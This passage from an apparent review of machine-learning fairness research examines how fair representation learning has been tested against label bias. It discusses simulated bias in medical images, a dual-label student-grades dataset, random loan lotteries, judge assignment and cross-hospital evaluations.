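The poor results with wrong labels are harder to understand. Suppose 80 per cent of patients with certain findings are ill, whether they are men or women, and the training data contain equal numbers of each sex. If half of the ill women are wrongly labelled "healthy", the recorded rate for women falls to 40 per cent. ERM then misses the ill women, while a model that ignores sex learns a rate of 60 per cent and flags everyone with these findings. FRL should therefore help, as adversarial debiasing did in Favier and colleagues' simulation of label bias,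 but it did not help on the medical images. Jones and colleagues do not explain why.

When ill women are missing from the data instead, FRL has less to correct in this example. Of every 100 women with the findings, 40 ill and 20 healthy women remain, so the recorded rate of illness is 67 per cent and ERM still flags them.

### Whether the original data were clean

These experiments assume that the data were unbiased before anyone altered them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) state this assumption in *De-Biased Representation Learning for Fairness with Unreliable Labels*. Because nobody can observe the ideal labels in real data, they "assume the observed data is clean" and then add bias by flipping up to 45 per cent of one group's positive training labels to negative and the same share of the other group's negative labels to positive. Two of their datasets are Adult and COMPAS, and using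 COMPAS this way treats arrests as a correct record of who committed a crime.

The researchers found that the accuracy of earlier FRL methods dropped sharply once the chance of a flip exceeded 25 per cent. Their own method held up better. It learns one set of features that contains the sensitive information and another that does not, and it gives less weight to a record when the sensitive features predict its label well. But the researchers raised one of the method's settings from 0.1 to 0.5 when they added a lot of bias. A hospital that did not know how many diagnoses its doctors had missed would not know when to change the setting.

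Jones and colleagues treat their unaltered medical images as unbiased, yet write in the same paper that "real-world datasets typically have some amount of pre-existing bias". One defence is that the experiment only needs to measure differences between models, which are all tested on the same images. If an existing flaw in the labels affects two versions of the experiment equally, it cancels out when we compare them.

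To see how far this defence goes, suppose again that 80 per cent of men and women with the findings have the disease, but that doctors had already missed 40 per cent of the ill women before the experiment began. The original data then record disease in 48 per cent of the women with these findings. The experimenter mislabels half of these recorded cases in the training set, which lowers the figure there to 24 per cent. ERM does not flag these women, whether it is trained on the original or the altered data. The sex-blind model learns a rate of 64 per cent from the original data and 52 per cent from the altered data, so it flags them in both cases. The table shows how much more accurate it is than ERM for these women.

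| Training data | Sex-blind model minus ERM, original test labels | Sex-blind model minus ERM, true diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −4 points | +60 points |
| With added bias | −4 points | +60 points |

The contrast between the rows is correct, because the added bias did not change the sex-blind model's advantage. But the experimenter would conclude that ERM was the better method for these women, when the sex-blind model was far better. The error would be smaller if the doctors had missed only a tenth of the ill women. ERM would then overlook these women only after the experimenter had added the bias, and the test would show 44 points of the true 60-point gain.

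The defence therefore works better for some of Jones and colleagues' findings than for others. Their comparison of blurred images, missing patients and wrong labels uses the same images and test labels throughout, so flaws already in the data probably matter less. The correlation with separability is calculated across different datasets, each with its own flaws. The claim that FRL does worse than ERM under a given bias depends directly on the test labels being correct.

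Jones and colleagues accept that added bias is unlikely to reproduce the full complexity of real bias. They tested each kind of bias separately, and it always affected half of the ill patients in one group. A real hospital might diagnose some ill women late and others not at all. The size of the bias could also matter a great deal, as it did with the coloured backgrounds.

The mislabelled patients were also a random half. If doctors mostly miss faint disease, an ERM model might copy their mistakes more closely than random ones. Researchers could test this by mislabelling the faintest cases first, varying how many they mislabel, and combining two kinds of bias. This would take more computing time but no new diagnoses. They would still be guessing how doctors make mistakes. Researchers can avoid that guess by letting people produce the biased labels, as in one set of student records.

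## Datasets with a biased and a fair label for each person

A dual-label dataset holds both the outcome a biased process recorded for each person and the outcome that person deserved or truly had. Researchers train a model on the biased labels, as a hospital would, and score it on the fair ones. In *Real-life performance of fairness interventions*, Lenders and Calders (2023) made what they believed was the first realistic dataset of this kind, using records of high-school students.

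They wanted an alternative to bias that experimenters add by hand, usually by changing labels at random. Lenders (2024) warns in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* that a developer who designs a method around one theory of discrimination may also simulate data from that theory, which makes the method look better than it is.

### Real exams and guessed grades

The records are from two Portuguese high schools in 2005 and 2006. Each record covers one student in one course, either maths or Portuguese, and includes the student's answers to questions about home, studies and free time. Grades run from 0 to 20, and 10 is a pass. The fair label is whether the student passed the third exam.

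Lenders treats the exam results as fair to both sexes, partly because every student sat the exam and teachers usually mark by set criteria. Lenders and Calders, in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, contrast this with hiring, where rejected applicants never get to show how well they would have done the job. Lenders also cites the similar pass rates of 84 per cent for girls and 81 per cent for boys, but this is weaker support because similar rates suggest fair marking only if the boys and girls were about equally good.

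The biased labels came from people who had not seen the exams. In a pilot study, participants predicted grades for the same eight students, but some participants saw profiles with each student's sex swapped. One student was a girl who had scored 13, and participants who thought she was a boy predicted lower grades for her (p = 0.023). Sex made no clear difference for students with stereotypically good habits, such as long hours of study.

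For the main study, in early 2022, 107 volunteers each judged four girls and four boys. This gave 428 girls and 428 boys, with one judge per student. Each profile had a name that indicated the student's sex and eight facts:

- the reason for choosing the school
- the parents' education
- study time
- absences
- how often the student went out
- alcohol consumption
- free time
- whether the student was in a relationship

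The participants ranked their eight students by expected performance and predicted a grade for each.

Some participants first saw information meant to trigger a stereotype about boys. One version showed three example students, two boys with grades of 5 and 10 and a girl with a 17. Another was a graph in which more than six absences made boys about 15 per cent more likely to fail, but girls only about 4 per cent. In the pilot, participants who saw the graph predicted a grade 3.0 points higher for the female version of one student's profile than for the male version, while those who saw no such information predicted a grade 0.6 points lower. The three example students did not have this effect.

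Lenders considered two ways to turn these judgements into labels. The simpler was to record a pass for every predicted grade of 10 or more, but this would have passed 100 of the 149 students who had failed. Most fairness methods are designed to find people who were wrongly denied a good outcome, so Lenders used the rankings instead. In each set of eight, Lenders labelled the two lowest-ranked students "fail" and the two highest "pass", and kept the real results for the middle four.

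| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 361 of 428 (84%) | 346 of 428 (81%) |
| Biased label is "pass" | 324 of 428 (76%) | 248 of 428 (58%) |
| Biased label is "pass", among those who passed | 307 of 361 (85%) | 241 of 346 (70%) |
| Biased label is "pass", among those who failed | 17 of 67 (25%) | 7 of 82 (9%) |

Boys were less likely than girls to get the label "pass" whether or not they had really passed. This suggests that participants held boys to a stricter standard, not just that they found boys harder to judge. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) proposes using signal detection theory, a method from psychology, to find bias in human labels when the true answers are known. The method separates how strict a judge is from how well the judge can tell cases apart.

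Half of the labels copy the exam results, so the labels are less purely human than they may seem. The ranking rule also creates errors, because it marks two students in every eight as failing, although on average only 1.4 in eight had failed the exam. Even a perfect judge would therefore have failed some students who passed. Of the 214 students ranked in the two lowest places, 159 had passed.

### How much of the bias is about sex

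Participants marked down students who studied little or drank a lot, and more of those students were boys than girls. Of the 272 students who studied for less than two hours, 184 were boys. Under the biased labels, 36 per cent of the boys and 32 per cent of the girls in this group wrongly fail. Among students who studied longer, 16 per cent of boys and 8 per cent of girls wrongly fail.

We can use these figures to estimate how much of the gap between boys and girls comes from study time, which the thesis does not calculate. Overall, participants wrongly failed 25 per cent of boys and 13 per cent of girls. If they had treated boys exactly like girls with the same study time, they would still have wrongly failed 18 per cent of the boys. Study time therefore accounts for a little under half of the gap. Among the heaviest drinkers (43 girls and 148 boys), participants wrongly failed 37 per cent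 of the girls and 34 per cent of the boys.

This makes the student data a harder test for FRL than labels flipped at random. A model that cannot tell boys from girls can still learn from the participants to underrate students who study little. FRL would also hide some of the information about study time and drinking, because both correlate with sex. That would remove part of the participants' prejudice, but also any information these habits provide about a student's actual chance of passing.

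### Equal pass rates for the wrong students

Lenders used the dataset to test massaging, which changes borderline training labels, and three other fairness methods:

- Situation testing looks for people whom the data treat worse than similar people in the other group, so that their labels can be corrected before training.
- Meta-fair learning builds a classifier that is as accurate as possible while satisfying a fairness constraint.
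- Exponentiated gradient reduction retrains an ordinary classifier several times, with different weights on its mistakes, until it meets a fairness goal.

For comparison, Lenders trained ordinary models on the fair labels and on the biased ones. Lenders used three kinds of classifier with every method except meta-fair learning. The scores were accuracy and the gap in predicted pass rates, averaged over ten test sets.

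On the exam results, the models trained on fair labels did best on both scores. Massaging and reduction narrowed the gap between boys and girls, but made the models less accurate than they were with no fairness method. Lenders calls this "window dressing", because similar shares of boys and girls get a pass but the students who get one do not necessarily deserve it. On the biased labels, both methods had looked effective. (The thesis also describes the ordinary models trained on biased labels as the worst on both scores, which is hard to reconcile with this result.)

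Situation testing combined with logistic regression did well on the exam results. Meta-fair learning kept acceptable accuracy but left a fairly large gap.

The counts in the table suggest that massaging did badly because it made more labels wrong than it corrected. To equalise the recorded pass rates, it has to change 38 boys' labels to "pass" and 38 girls' labels to "fail". If it chose these students at random, about 22 of the boys and 36 of the girls would have earned a pass, so it would correct about 24 labels and make 52 wrong. Massaging chooses borderline cases, so it should do somewhat better, but few girls had a wrong "pass" label for it to correct.

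Legast and colleagues found that massaging helped under label bias, but they had lowered only the men's scores. Lenders's participants also failed 54 girls who had actually passed, and massaging adds to those errors.

Because 83 per cent of the students passed, a model that predicts that everyone will pass is 83 per cent accurate on the exam results, has no gap between the sexes in predicted pass rates, and satisfies equalised odds. But it would not help a school find the students who need help, so a test on this dataset should also report how many of the failing students a model finds.

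### Ten methods on the same students

In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used the student data to benchmark ten fairness methods, with sex and parents' education as the sensitive attributes. They trained neural networks on the biased labels, varied how strongly each method enforced fairness, and averaged the results over five random splits.

As the models became fairer, their accuracy fell when measured against the biased labels but rose when measured against the exam results. The methods with the best compromise between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels did worse on the exam results, so using the biased labels to choose a method would have led to a poor choice.

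This seems to conflict with Lenders's finding that reduction, also one of the ten methods, made predictions fairer but less accurate. One possible explanation is that a method can equalise pass rates by passing more boys or by failing more girls. Changing 76 randomly chosen boys from "fail" to "pass" would make about 44 labels right and 32 wrong, so the labels would be more accurate overall. Failing 76 girls instead would make them much less accurate. Neither study reports which of these its methods did, and the two also use different classifiers and sensitive attributes.

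The ten methods include two forms of FRL, the original method of Zemel and colleagues and the adversarial method LAFTR. Defrance and colleagues describe the result on the student data for the methods in general, without singling out either of these. Their tables of scores cover a census task, predicting who has public health insurance, on an ordinary split of the data.

On that task, a model without any fairness method had an AUC of 81.2 per cent. The method of Zemel and colleagues scored 63.0 per cent whenever it met the fairness limits. LAFTR's score depended on how equal the groups' average predictions had to be. In the simplest version, with two groups, it scored 81.3 per cent under a limit that the ordinary model already met, 80.8 under a stricter limit and 65.4 under the strictest. One would expect these losses when the test data resemble the training data, and one can infer little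 from them about how FRL would do on fair labels.

### Modelling the participants' mistakes

*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) describes the labelling mistakes in a short program and trains a neural network through it, instead of imposing equal rates. The network predicts the fair label, and the program converts this into a prediction of the biased label using the formula from Favier and colleagues' model of label bias. The formula needs two error rates, which can differ between boys and girls. The first, a, is the chance that a student who passed is labelled "fail", and the second, b, is the chance that a student who failed is labelled "pass".

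In the ranking labels, 30 per cent of the boys who really passed are labelled "fail" (a = 0.30), and 9 per cent of those who really failed are labelled "pass" (b = 0.09). If 58 per cent of a certain kind of boy are labelled "pass", the network learns to predict that about 80 per cent of them really passed, because 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.09 is about 0.58.

When scored on the exam results, this method had a higher F1 score than three alternatives: leaving out the student's sex, massaging, and adjusting an ordinary model's predictions to equalise pass rates. The alternatives wrongly seemed better when scored on the biased labels. The method did not come as close to matching a model trained on the fair labels as it had in simulations, probably because the participants' mistakes depended on more than sex. Simpler versions of the method, such as one that assumed no failing student had the label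 "pass", did better. Adriaensen and colleagues suggest that their estimates of b may have been poor because only 67 girls and 82 boys had failed.

The comparison favours their method, because they estimated the rates a and b from the fair labels, while the alternatives used no information from those labels. They could not have learned a and b together with the classifier from the biased labels alone, just as the hospital could not tell from its archive which of two explanations was right.

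They do show that a modest sample can be enough. To estimate an error rate to within a margin e, with a given level of confidence, it takes at most

n = ln(2 / (1 − confidence)) / (2e²)

people. For a margin of 10 percentage points and 95 per cent confidence, this is about 184. A hospital that wanted to know how often its doctors missed disease in women would need 184 women who were truly ill. If 30 per cent of its women were ill, specialists would have to reread about 610 women's X-rays. The formula is cautious, and the usual approximation gives 96 ill women, or about 320 rereadings. In a simulation, small errors in the assumed rate did little harm.

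Adriaensen and colleagues used a second dual-label dataset, based on the celebrity photograph collection CelebA, which includes a label for whether a person's mouth is slightly open. Other researchers had found labels like this one inconsistent and published a cleaned version of it. When tested against the cleaned labels, a network trained on them had an F1 score about 10 per cent higher than one trained on the original labels.

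The errors were related to whether the person was smiling or had high cheekbones and whether the photograph was blurry, so Adriaensen and colleagues treated these as the sensitive attributes. Their method recovered part of the lost accuracy, and did much better when it corrected for all three at once.

Photographs resemble X-rays more than a table of study habits does, but this would be an awkward test of FRL. A smile often parts the lips, so removing information about smiling from the features would also remove much of the evidence for an open mouth.

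### The comparison still missing for FRL

Neither Lenders nor Adriaensen and colleagues tested an FRL method on the student data. They came closest by leaving out the student's sex, but a network can still infer it. The dual-label studies therefore do not yet show whether FRL works better than ERM on biased labels made by people.

The experiment would take little work. Defrance and colleagues have published code that includes both FRL methods and both sets of labels. A researcher could train FRL and ERM on the biased labels, train another ERM model on the exam results, and score all of them on the exam results of students left out of training. To get a fourth model, the researcher could take the ERM model trained on the biased labels and retrain its last layer on a few dozen fair labels.

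With 856 records, the experiment could detect only fairly large differences. If two models made different predictions for 10 per cent of the students, the difference in their accuracy would be uncertain by about ±2 percentage points. The experiment would still be worth running, because simulated data and medical images gave conflicting evidence on label bias.

### Health costs and illness

Hospitals and insurers sometimes record two measures of the same thing for their own purposes. *Fairness On The Ground* notes that fairness researchers often acknowledge that labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias. They can do so when they have a second measure, provided people can agree on which of the two is fair.

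The best-known case is an American healthcare algorithm that used the cost of care as a stand-in for need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examines the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital, along with their costs and medical records. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3 per cent of scores for a programme that gives extra help to people with complex health needs.

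At the cutoff score for this selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3 per cent more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Lower spending per condition on Black patients helps to explain this gap. Across the whole sample, Black patients had an average of 1.9 active conditions and cost $8,442 each, while White patients had 1.2 and cost $7,540. That is roughly $4,400 per condition for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

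Obermeyer and colleagues treat health as the fair measure because the programme exists to help people with complex health needs. An insurer concerned mainly with its spending could argue that cost was the right thing to predict. The number of chronic conditions may also be a biased measure of health, since it counts only those that doctors have diagnosed. If doctors overlook illness more often in Black patients, the true gap is larger than the measured one. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also looked at laboratory results and vital signs, such as blood sugar and blood pressure, which depend less on a doctor's judgement.

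Even an accurate measure of illness may not be quite the right label. The programme should ideally go to those who would benefit most, and health systems assume that these are the people with the greatest needs. Checking this assumption would require comparing outcomes for similar patients with and without the programme.

This case also shows how basic FRL could do harm. It enforces demographic parity, so it would select the same proportion of Black patients as of White patients. Black patients made up about 12 per cent of the sample, so they would make up about 12 per cent of those selected, compared with 17.7 per cent under the biased algorithm and 46.5 per cent after correction. Hiding race would have lowered Black patients' share of the programme when it should have risen, because they were sicker. Training on a better label would have addressed the problem directly.

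### Blood oxygen and knee pain

A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger, and it can read too high in people with darker skin. A laboratory test of arterial blood is more accurate and serves as the reference. A researcher could train a model to predict low oxygen as recorded by the oximeter, then score its predictions against the blood test.

The blood test is the obvious fair label, but not every patient has one. Drawing blood from an artery is painful, and doctors do it mostly for patients who are seriously ill. If doctors use the oximeter to decide who needs the test, the fair label may be missing for patients whose oximeter overestimates their oxygen level. The two measurements must also be taken close together, since a patient's oxygen level can change within minutes.

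The fair label is harder to identify for knee arthritis. Radiologists grade the damage visible on an X-ray, and patients report their pain. Patients with the same grade can have very different amounts of pain. If the grading scale omits kinds of damage that are more common in one group, the grades understate that group's disease, and reported pain may be the fairer label.

A radiologist could object that pain also depends on things outside the knee, such as other illnesses or stress, and that people describe the same pain differently. If FRL trained on the grades predicted pain better than ERM did, this would suggest that FRL is useful to a clinic that wants to relieve pain, but it would be weaker evidence that FRL helps a surgeon identify damaged joints.

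### Limits of a second label

The three studies of the student data are not independent evidence, because they use the same 856 records and 107 participants. The participants were volunteers from social media and survey exchanges, not teachers, and they judged strangers from eight facts. Teachers who know their students might make different mistakes. Some students also appear twice, once for maths and once for Portuguese, so a random split can put the same person in both the training and the test data. Lenders warns against generalising from the dataset to other decisions.

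The exam results may also contain older bias, because some students could afford private lessons before the exam and others could not. Lenders therefore advises against using the dataset to test whether a method makes up for unequal opportunities. Defrance and colleagues call the exam results "unbiased" for convenience, but say they are only less biased than the participants' guesses.

A second label also corrects only the label, not the selection of people in the dataset. Lenders and Calders left out every student with a grade of 0. If more boys than girls got a 0, the remaining boys would look better than boys in general, and relabelling the remaining students would not reveal it. A method that works on the student data also may not work under selection bias. *Influence of Label and Selection Bias on Fairness Interventions* (2025) reports that the type of bias affects how well such methods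 work, and Legast and colleagues call for research on several types of bias at once.

Presentation disparities are a particular gap in these datasets because they are the only kind of bias for which FRL clearly helped in the medical experiments of Jones and colleagues. Suppose a hospital's doctors diagnose women correctly but late, so that every ill woman in the archive has advanced disease. Specialists who reread the X-rays would confirm every label, so the biased and fair labels would be identical. Software trained on the archive might still miss early disease in women. To test this, the hospital would need X-rays of women with early disease, which its archive lacks.

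## Test data collected by random assignment, elsewhere or later

Relabelling an archive can't add the women with early disease who are missing from it. To include them, the hospital needs test data collected in another way, which sometimes exist. For example, a lender may have granted loans by lottery, or another hospital may have X-rayed different patients. Such a test set differs from the training data, but it may have its own biases.

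### Loans granted at random

A lender can lend to some applicants it would normally reject to learn how they repay. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, accepted 1,967 applicants at random, including people it would otherwise have rejected. In *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues used these loans to test models trained on data from 39,579 clients accepted in the usual way. They counted a loan as bad if the customer was behind on payments for at least three months in a row.

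Among the usual clients, 39 per cent of loans were bad, compared with 66 per cent of loans made at random. Testing a model on held-back usual clients therefore gave an AUC that was off by about 0.12 as an estimate for all applicants. The AUC on the random loans was about 0.80.

Kozodoi and colleagues also used the random loans to check a cheaper substitute. They kept the rejected applicants in the test set and drew an outcome for each one, using the probability of default implied by an earlier scoring model. Averaged over many repetitions, the estimated AUC was off by only about 0.01. In simulations, the substitute was still more accurate than testing on accepted clients alone when they added random errors to the probabilities or shifted the overall level of the probabilities. Neither change represents a lender that overestimates risk only for women, and outcomes drawn from such a lender's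 scores would carry the same bias into the test set.

One training method in the study, related to FRL, learns features that make the accepted clients look more like the whole population of applicants while keeping as much other information as possible. It reached an AUC of 0.73, well below the 0.80 of a model trained on the accepted clients with no correction. The researchers attribute the poor result to the difficulty of compressing 2,409 features. This is only indirect evidence about FRL, because the method tries to remove the effect of the lender's choices, not a sensitive attribute. But it is a rare case in which a method that changes the features to correct a real bias was tested on real data without that bias.

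The figures are not quite consistent with a single population of applicants. The dataset has 18,047 rejected applications, so the company seems to have accepted 69 per cent of applications outside the random sample. At that rate, even if every rejected applicant had defaulted, the overall share of bad loans would have been 58 per cent, lower than the 66 per cent in the random sample. The paper puts the company's historical acceptance rate at 20 to 40 per cent, so many rejected applications are probably missing from the dataset. This doesn't affect the random loans, but it makes it harder to say exactly how the training data differ from them.

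### What chance corrects

A random draw does not depend on a person's features, group or outcome. For people chosen this way,

P(recorded label | features, group, chosen at random) = P(recorded label | features, group)

Random assignment removes the selection bias, but the training and test data still use recorded labels, and randomising who gets a label does not make the labels more accurate. Suppose the hospital X-rayed a random sample of women and had its usual doctors read the images. Among women with findings that mean disease in 60 per cent of cases, the doctors would still record it in only 45 per cent.

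Repayment is a more reliable label than a doubtful diagnosis, because a lender knows whether the money arrived. But even accurate repayment records can reflect unfair treatment. If a lender charged women more interest, more of them would fall behind. The lottery also covers only people who applied, so the random loans, like the ordinary ones, leave out women who didn't apply because they expected a refusal.

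At the usual rate of 39 per cent, about 530 fewer of the 1,967 random loans would have gone bad. In estimating profit, Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan of $375 and, in one example, a loss of half of what a defaulting customer owes. On those assumptions, the test set cost roughly $100,000 in lost principal. Many lenders could afford that, yet the researchers know of only a few earlier studies with similar data. Borrowers were harmed too, since about 1,300 of them fell behind on loans that the company would often have refused them.

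### Judges, songs and scans

Courts would not release defendants at random, but some assign cases to judges almost at random. Kleinberg and colleagues relied on this in their study of bail. Judges who see similar defendants release different shares of them, so the records of lenient judges include outcomes that would have gone unobserved if stricter judges had detained the same defendants.

Suppose two judges each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient one releases 900, of whom 180 fail to return to court, and the strict one releases 700, of whom 105 fail to return. A researcher can test an algorithm by having it pick another 200 people to jail from the lenient judge's 900. If fewer than 105 of the remaining 700 failed to return, the algorithm did better than the strict judge while releasing the same number of people.

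The lenient judge's records make a more useful test set because fewer outcomes are missing. The true rate of failure to return lies between 18 and 28 per cent on the lenient judge's records, and between 10.5 and 40.5 per cent on the strict judge's. But the missing outcomes may be mostly from one group. If the lenient judge released 95 per cent of white defendants and 80 per cent of Black defendants, the rate would be uncertain by 5 points for white defendants and 20 points for Black defendants. If the outcome were a new arrest, randomly assigning judges would also not correct for unequal policing.

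Randomising is easiest to justify for recommender systems, which predict what people will like, because a bad recommendation does little harm. The music dataset Yahoo! R3 contains users' ratings of songs they chose themselves, plus ratings from 5,400 listeners who each rated ten songs that the researchers picked at random. For a smaller dataset called Coat, 290 people each rated 24 coats they had selected and 16 random ones. KuaiRand comes from a video app that inserted randomly chosen clips into people's feeds.

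A model can be trained on ratings of items that users chose and tested on ratings of items assigned at random. This corrects for which songs people chose to rate, but not for which people took part. It would test FRL only if a sensitive attribute of the users or the items, such as a singer's sex, biased the training ratings but not the random ones. A listener who marks down songs by women will also do so for randomly assigned songs, so that bias would remain in the test set.

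A hospital can't deny scans at random to women who seem ill, but it could offer X-rays to a random sample of women in its area, in addition to those whom doctors refer. This would help the hospital whose doctors diagnose women late, because the sample would include women with early-stage disease. Specialists would have to supply the labels.

But the random sample would have to be large, because disease is rarer in the general population than in the hospital's archive. If 2 per cent of the women in the area were ill, finding the 120 ill women needed for even a rough estimate of the true positive rate would take about 6,000 X-rays. Thousands of healthy women would receive radiation for no medical reason, and some would get false alarms. Many would sensibly decline, and if the women who accepted were mostly those with a cough, the test set would again have selection bias.

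### Records from a less discriminatory time

Social change sometimes produces a different test set without anyone planning it. In *Discrimination aware decision tree learning*, Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2010) wanted classifiers that predict well without discriminating, even though the historical labels result from discrimination. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) define the task as maximising accuracy while keeping discrimination out of the predictions on test data. These two goals conflict if the test labels are also discriminatory. The 2010 study therefore used census data from periods with different levels of discrimination, so that a model could be trained on the more discriminatory period and tested on the less discriminatory one.

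Testing on data from a later period can lead to the right conclusion even if some discrimination remains. Suppose that, among people with certain qualifications, 60 per cent of men hold a high-status job, and 60 per cent of women would too if employers treated them equally. In the earlier census, discrimination kept out a quarter of the women who would have held such a job, so only 45 per cent of women held one. As with the X-rays, an ERM model then predicts a high-status job only for the men, while a sex-blind model trained on equal numbers of men and women predicts one for both.

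If discrimination later keeps out only a tenth of the women who would have had such a job, 54 per cent of the women hold one. The sex-blind model then classifies 54 per cent of the women correctly and ERM 46 per cent, a lead of 8 points, compared with 20 without discrimination. If a fifth are still kept out, 48 per cent hold such a job and ERM is more accurate. The two models are equally accurate when one in six is kept out. A researcher would need to know whether the share kept out at the time of the later census was above or below one in six, which the census doesn't record.

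Women's share of good jobs might rise over the decades because employers discriminate less, because more women work full time, or because women study different subjects that the census groups together. In each case the sex-blind model would look better on the later data, but only in the first would this be because it had corrected for discrimination in the earlier data. In the other two, its predictions would fit better only because they happened to match the direction of social change.

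### Another hospital

A second hospital is the most common source of different medical data. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviews 78 studies, of which 27 tested a model at a centre that had supplied no training data. Accuracy there fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points. Only 11 of the 78 checked results for different groups of mothers, and none validated a remedy for unfairness on new patients.

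Tests of FRL often use data from only one collection. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026), for example, compares a new method with six others on 34,809 test images from CheXpert.

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, show that software can be fair in one place and much less fair in another. They trained software to recognise skin conditions from photographs and patient information, using 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states. How often its top three predictions included the right condition differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the gap was 12.86 points.

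To find out why, Schrouff and colleagues tested which parts of the data had changed. They weighted the patients so that, for example, both places had the same mix of ages and sexes, and then checked whether the conditions were still unequally common. They found changes at every step:

- The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 instead of 40.
- Among patients of the same age and sex, three of the 27 categories of skin condition were significantly more or less common.
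- The images differed even for patients of the same age and sex with the same condition. Among women over 65 with one kind of growth, the median case had three photographs in the US and five in Colombia.

Any of these could have widened the gap, and so could things that neither dataset records. The tests also have less power when there are few patients, so part of the data may seem stable only because it is poorly measured. The second experiment shows that patients can vary this much even within a single medical centre. The researchers trained a model on 17,641 patients from general intensive care units to predict who would stay more than three days, and tested it on 10,442 patients from the same centre's cardiac units.

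They then adjusted the predictions to satisfy equalised odds across age groups. This worked almost perfectly in the general units, where the accuracy gap between age groups fell from 7 points to 0.8. But in the cardiac units, the equalised-odds gap grew from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap reached 11.4 points. The fairness of the same adjusted software depended on the unit, which is hard to reconcile with treating fairness as a property of the software.

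The adjustment is not FRL, but the reason it failed also applies to FRL. An equalised-odds gap is guaranteed to stay the same on new data if the software's inputs for ill men have the same distribution as before, and the same is true for healthy men, ill women and healthy women. Patients in a cardiac unit have different illnesses and treatments, so this condition does not hold.

### A good result for adversarial training

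The largest of these studies did include FRL, which did well. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from Boston, and tested them on five other collections, including one from Spain and one from Vietnam. For each disease, they measured the gap between groups in the share of patients with the disease whom a model missed. For the label "No Finding", they measured the gap in how often a model wrongly declared ill patients healthy.

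Models that were fairer in Boston were not reliably fairer elsewhere. For detecting fluid around the lungs, with groups defined by age, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98. For detecting collapsed lungs, with groups defined by sex and race, it was −0.50, so models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. The correlation was negative for 5 of the 16 combinations of task and attribute.

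Yang and colleagues then asked which method a developer should choose with only the Boston data. They kept the models whose overall AUC there was close to that of the best ERM model, then picked the one with the smallest gap in Boston for each method. Across 42 combinations of collection, task and attribute, the adversarial method DANN, a form of FRL, had the smallest average gap on the new data. Choosing the model whose features revealed least about the group also worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. This is useful because a hospital can measure this leakage without correct diagnoses.

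Yang and colleagues' result is probably the best evidence for FRL from real medical data. It deserves some weight, but less than the reported p-value of about 10⁻¹¹⁷ suggests. A rank test on two sets of 42 results can't produce a p-value nearly that small, so the test must have counted resampled versions of the same results as separate observations. Zong and colleagues also trained on one collection and tested on another, but found no significant advantage for any method. The disagreement may be partly because they compared AUCs, whereas Yang and colleagues compared error rates at a fixed threshold.

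Some of the smaller gaps may also come from levelling down, which can't be detected from the average gap. Yang and colleagues warn that enforcing equal error rates often lowers performance.

The researchers wanted realistic test conditions rather than unbiased test data, and every distribution they examined had shifted. For one model trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR, which was collected in Boston, the rate of wrongly declaring patients healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. This could be due to a new scanner, sicker women, or Boston doctors labeling women's X-rays differently. We can't tell which from the Boston records alone, just as we couldn't tell from the hospital's archive whether its doctors had missed ill women.

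Newer studies have the same limitation. Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Mitigation*, replaced the last layer of a network with a set of decision trees and added active learning, in which the software selects the most useful examples for training. They report less bias within a single dataset and across CheXpert and MIMIC. This suggests that the method still reduces bias when the hospital changes, but it doesn't show whether the method finds patients whom doctors at both hospitals overlook.

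The local test still matters most to a hospital about to install the software, because the software will affect its own patients. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review, found that models lost up to 24 per cent of their specificity on outside data, and it recommends local testing before clinical use. Local testing can warn the hospital that something is wrong, but the result can't be blamed on or credited to FRL, because no second hospital differs from the first only in the bias.

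### Benchmarks of faces

Benchmark makers can choose their test images instead of using whatever images a hospital has. For *Face4FairShifts*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 100,000 images of faces in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They paid 66 people to label the images, with at least three people labelling each one. They kept the majority label, and a team of five checked samples. The labels cover 15 attributes, including gender, race, age, smiles and glasses.

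A researcher can train a model on photographs and test it on sketches. The links between attributes also change from style to style, which a test of FRL needs. If women smile more than men in the photographs but not in the sketches, a model that uses gender to predict smiles should do worse on the sketches. But sketches lack colour and texture, so the model may fail for reasons unrelated to gender. Nothing in the collection makes any of the four styles unbiased. Lin and colleagues present the differing links as a challenge for models and don't offer any style as the fair reference.

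Majority voting removes careless mistakes but would keep those that most annotators share, such as reading a neutral female face as unfriendly. The "gender" of a cartoon is also whatever most viewers take it to be.

Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE, 2025) has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, who consented to the use of their pictures. They reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, which makes these sensitive attributes much more trustworthy than guesses. The task labels are also easy to check when the task is to find a face or mark the position of an elbow. Researchers can therefore use FHIBE to test whether a face detector works equally well for different people. But it can't replace a hospital's missing diagnoses, and FRL would still need a training set with a known bias, which FHIBE lacks.

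### Balancing the test set

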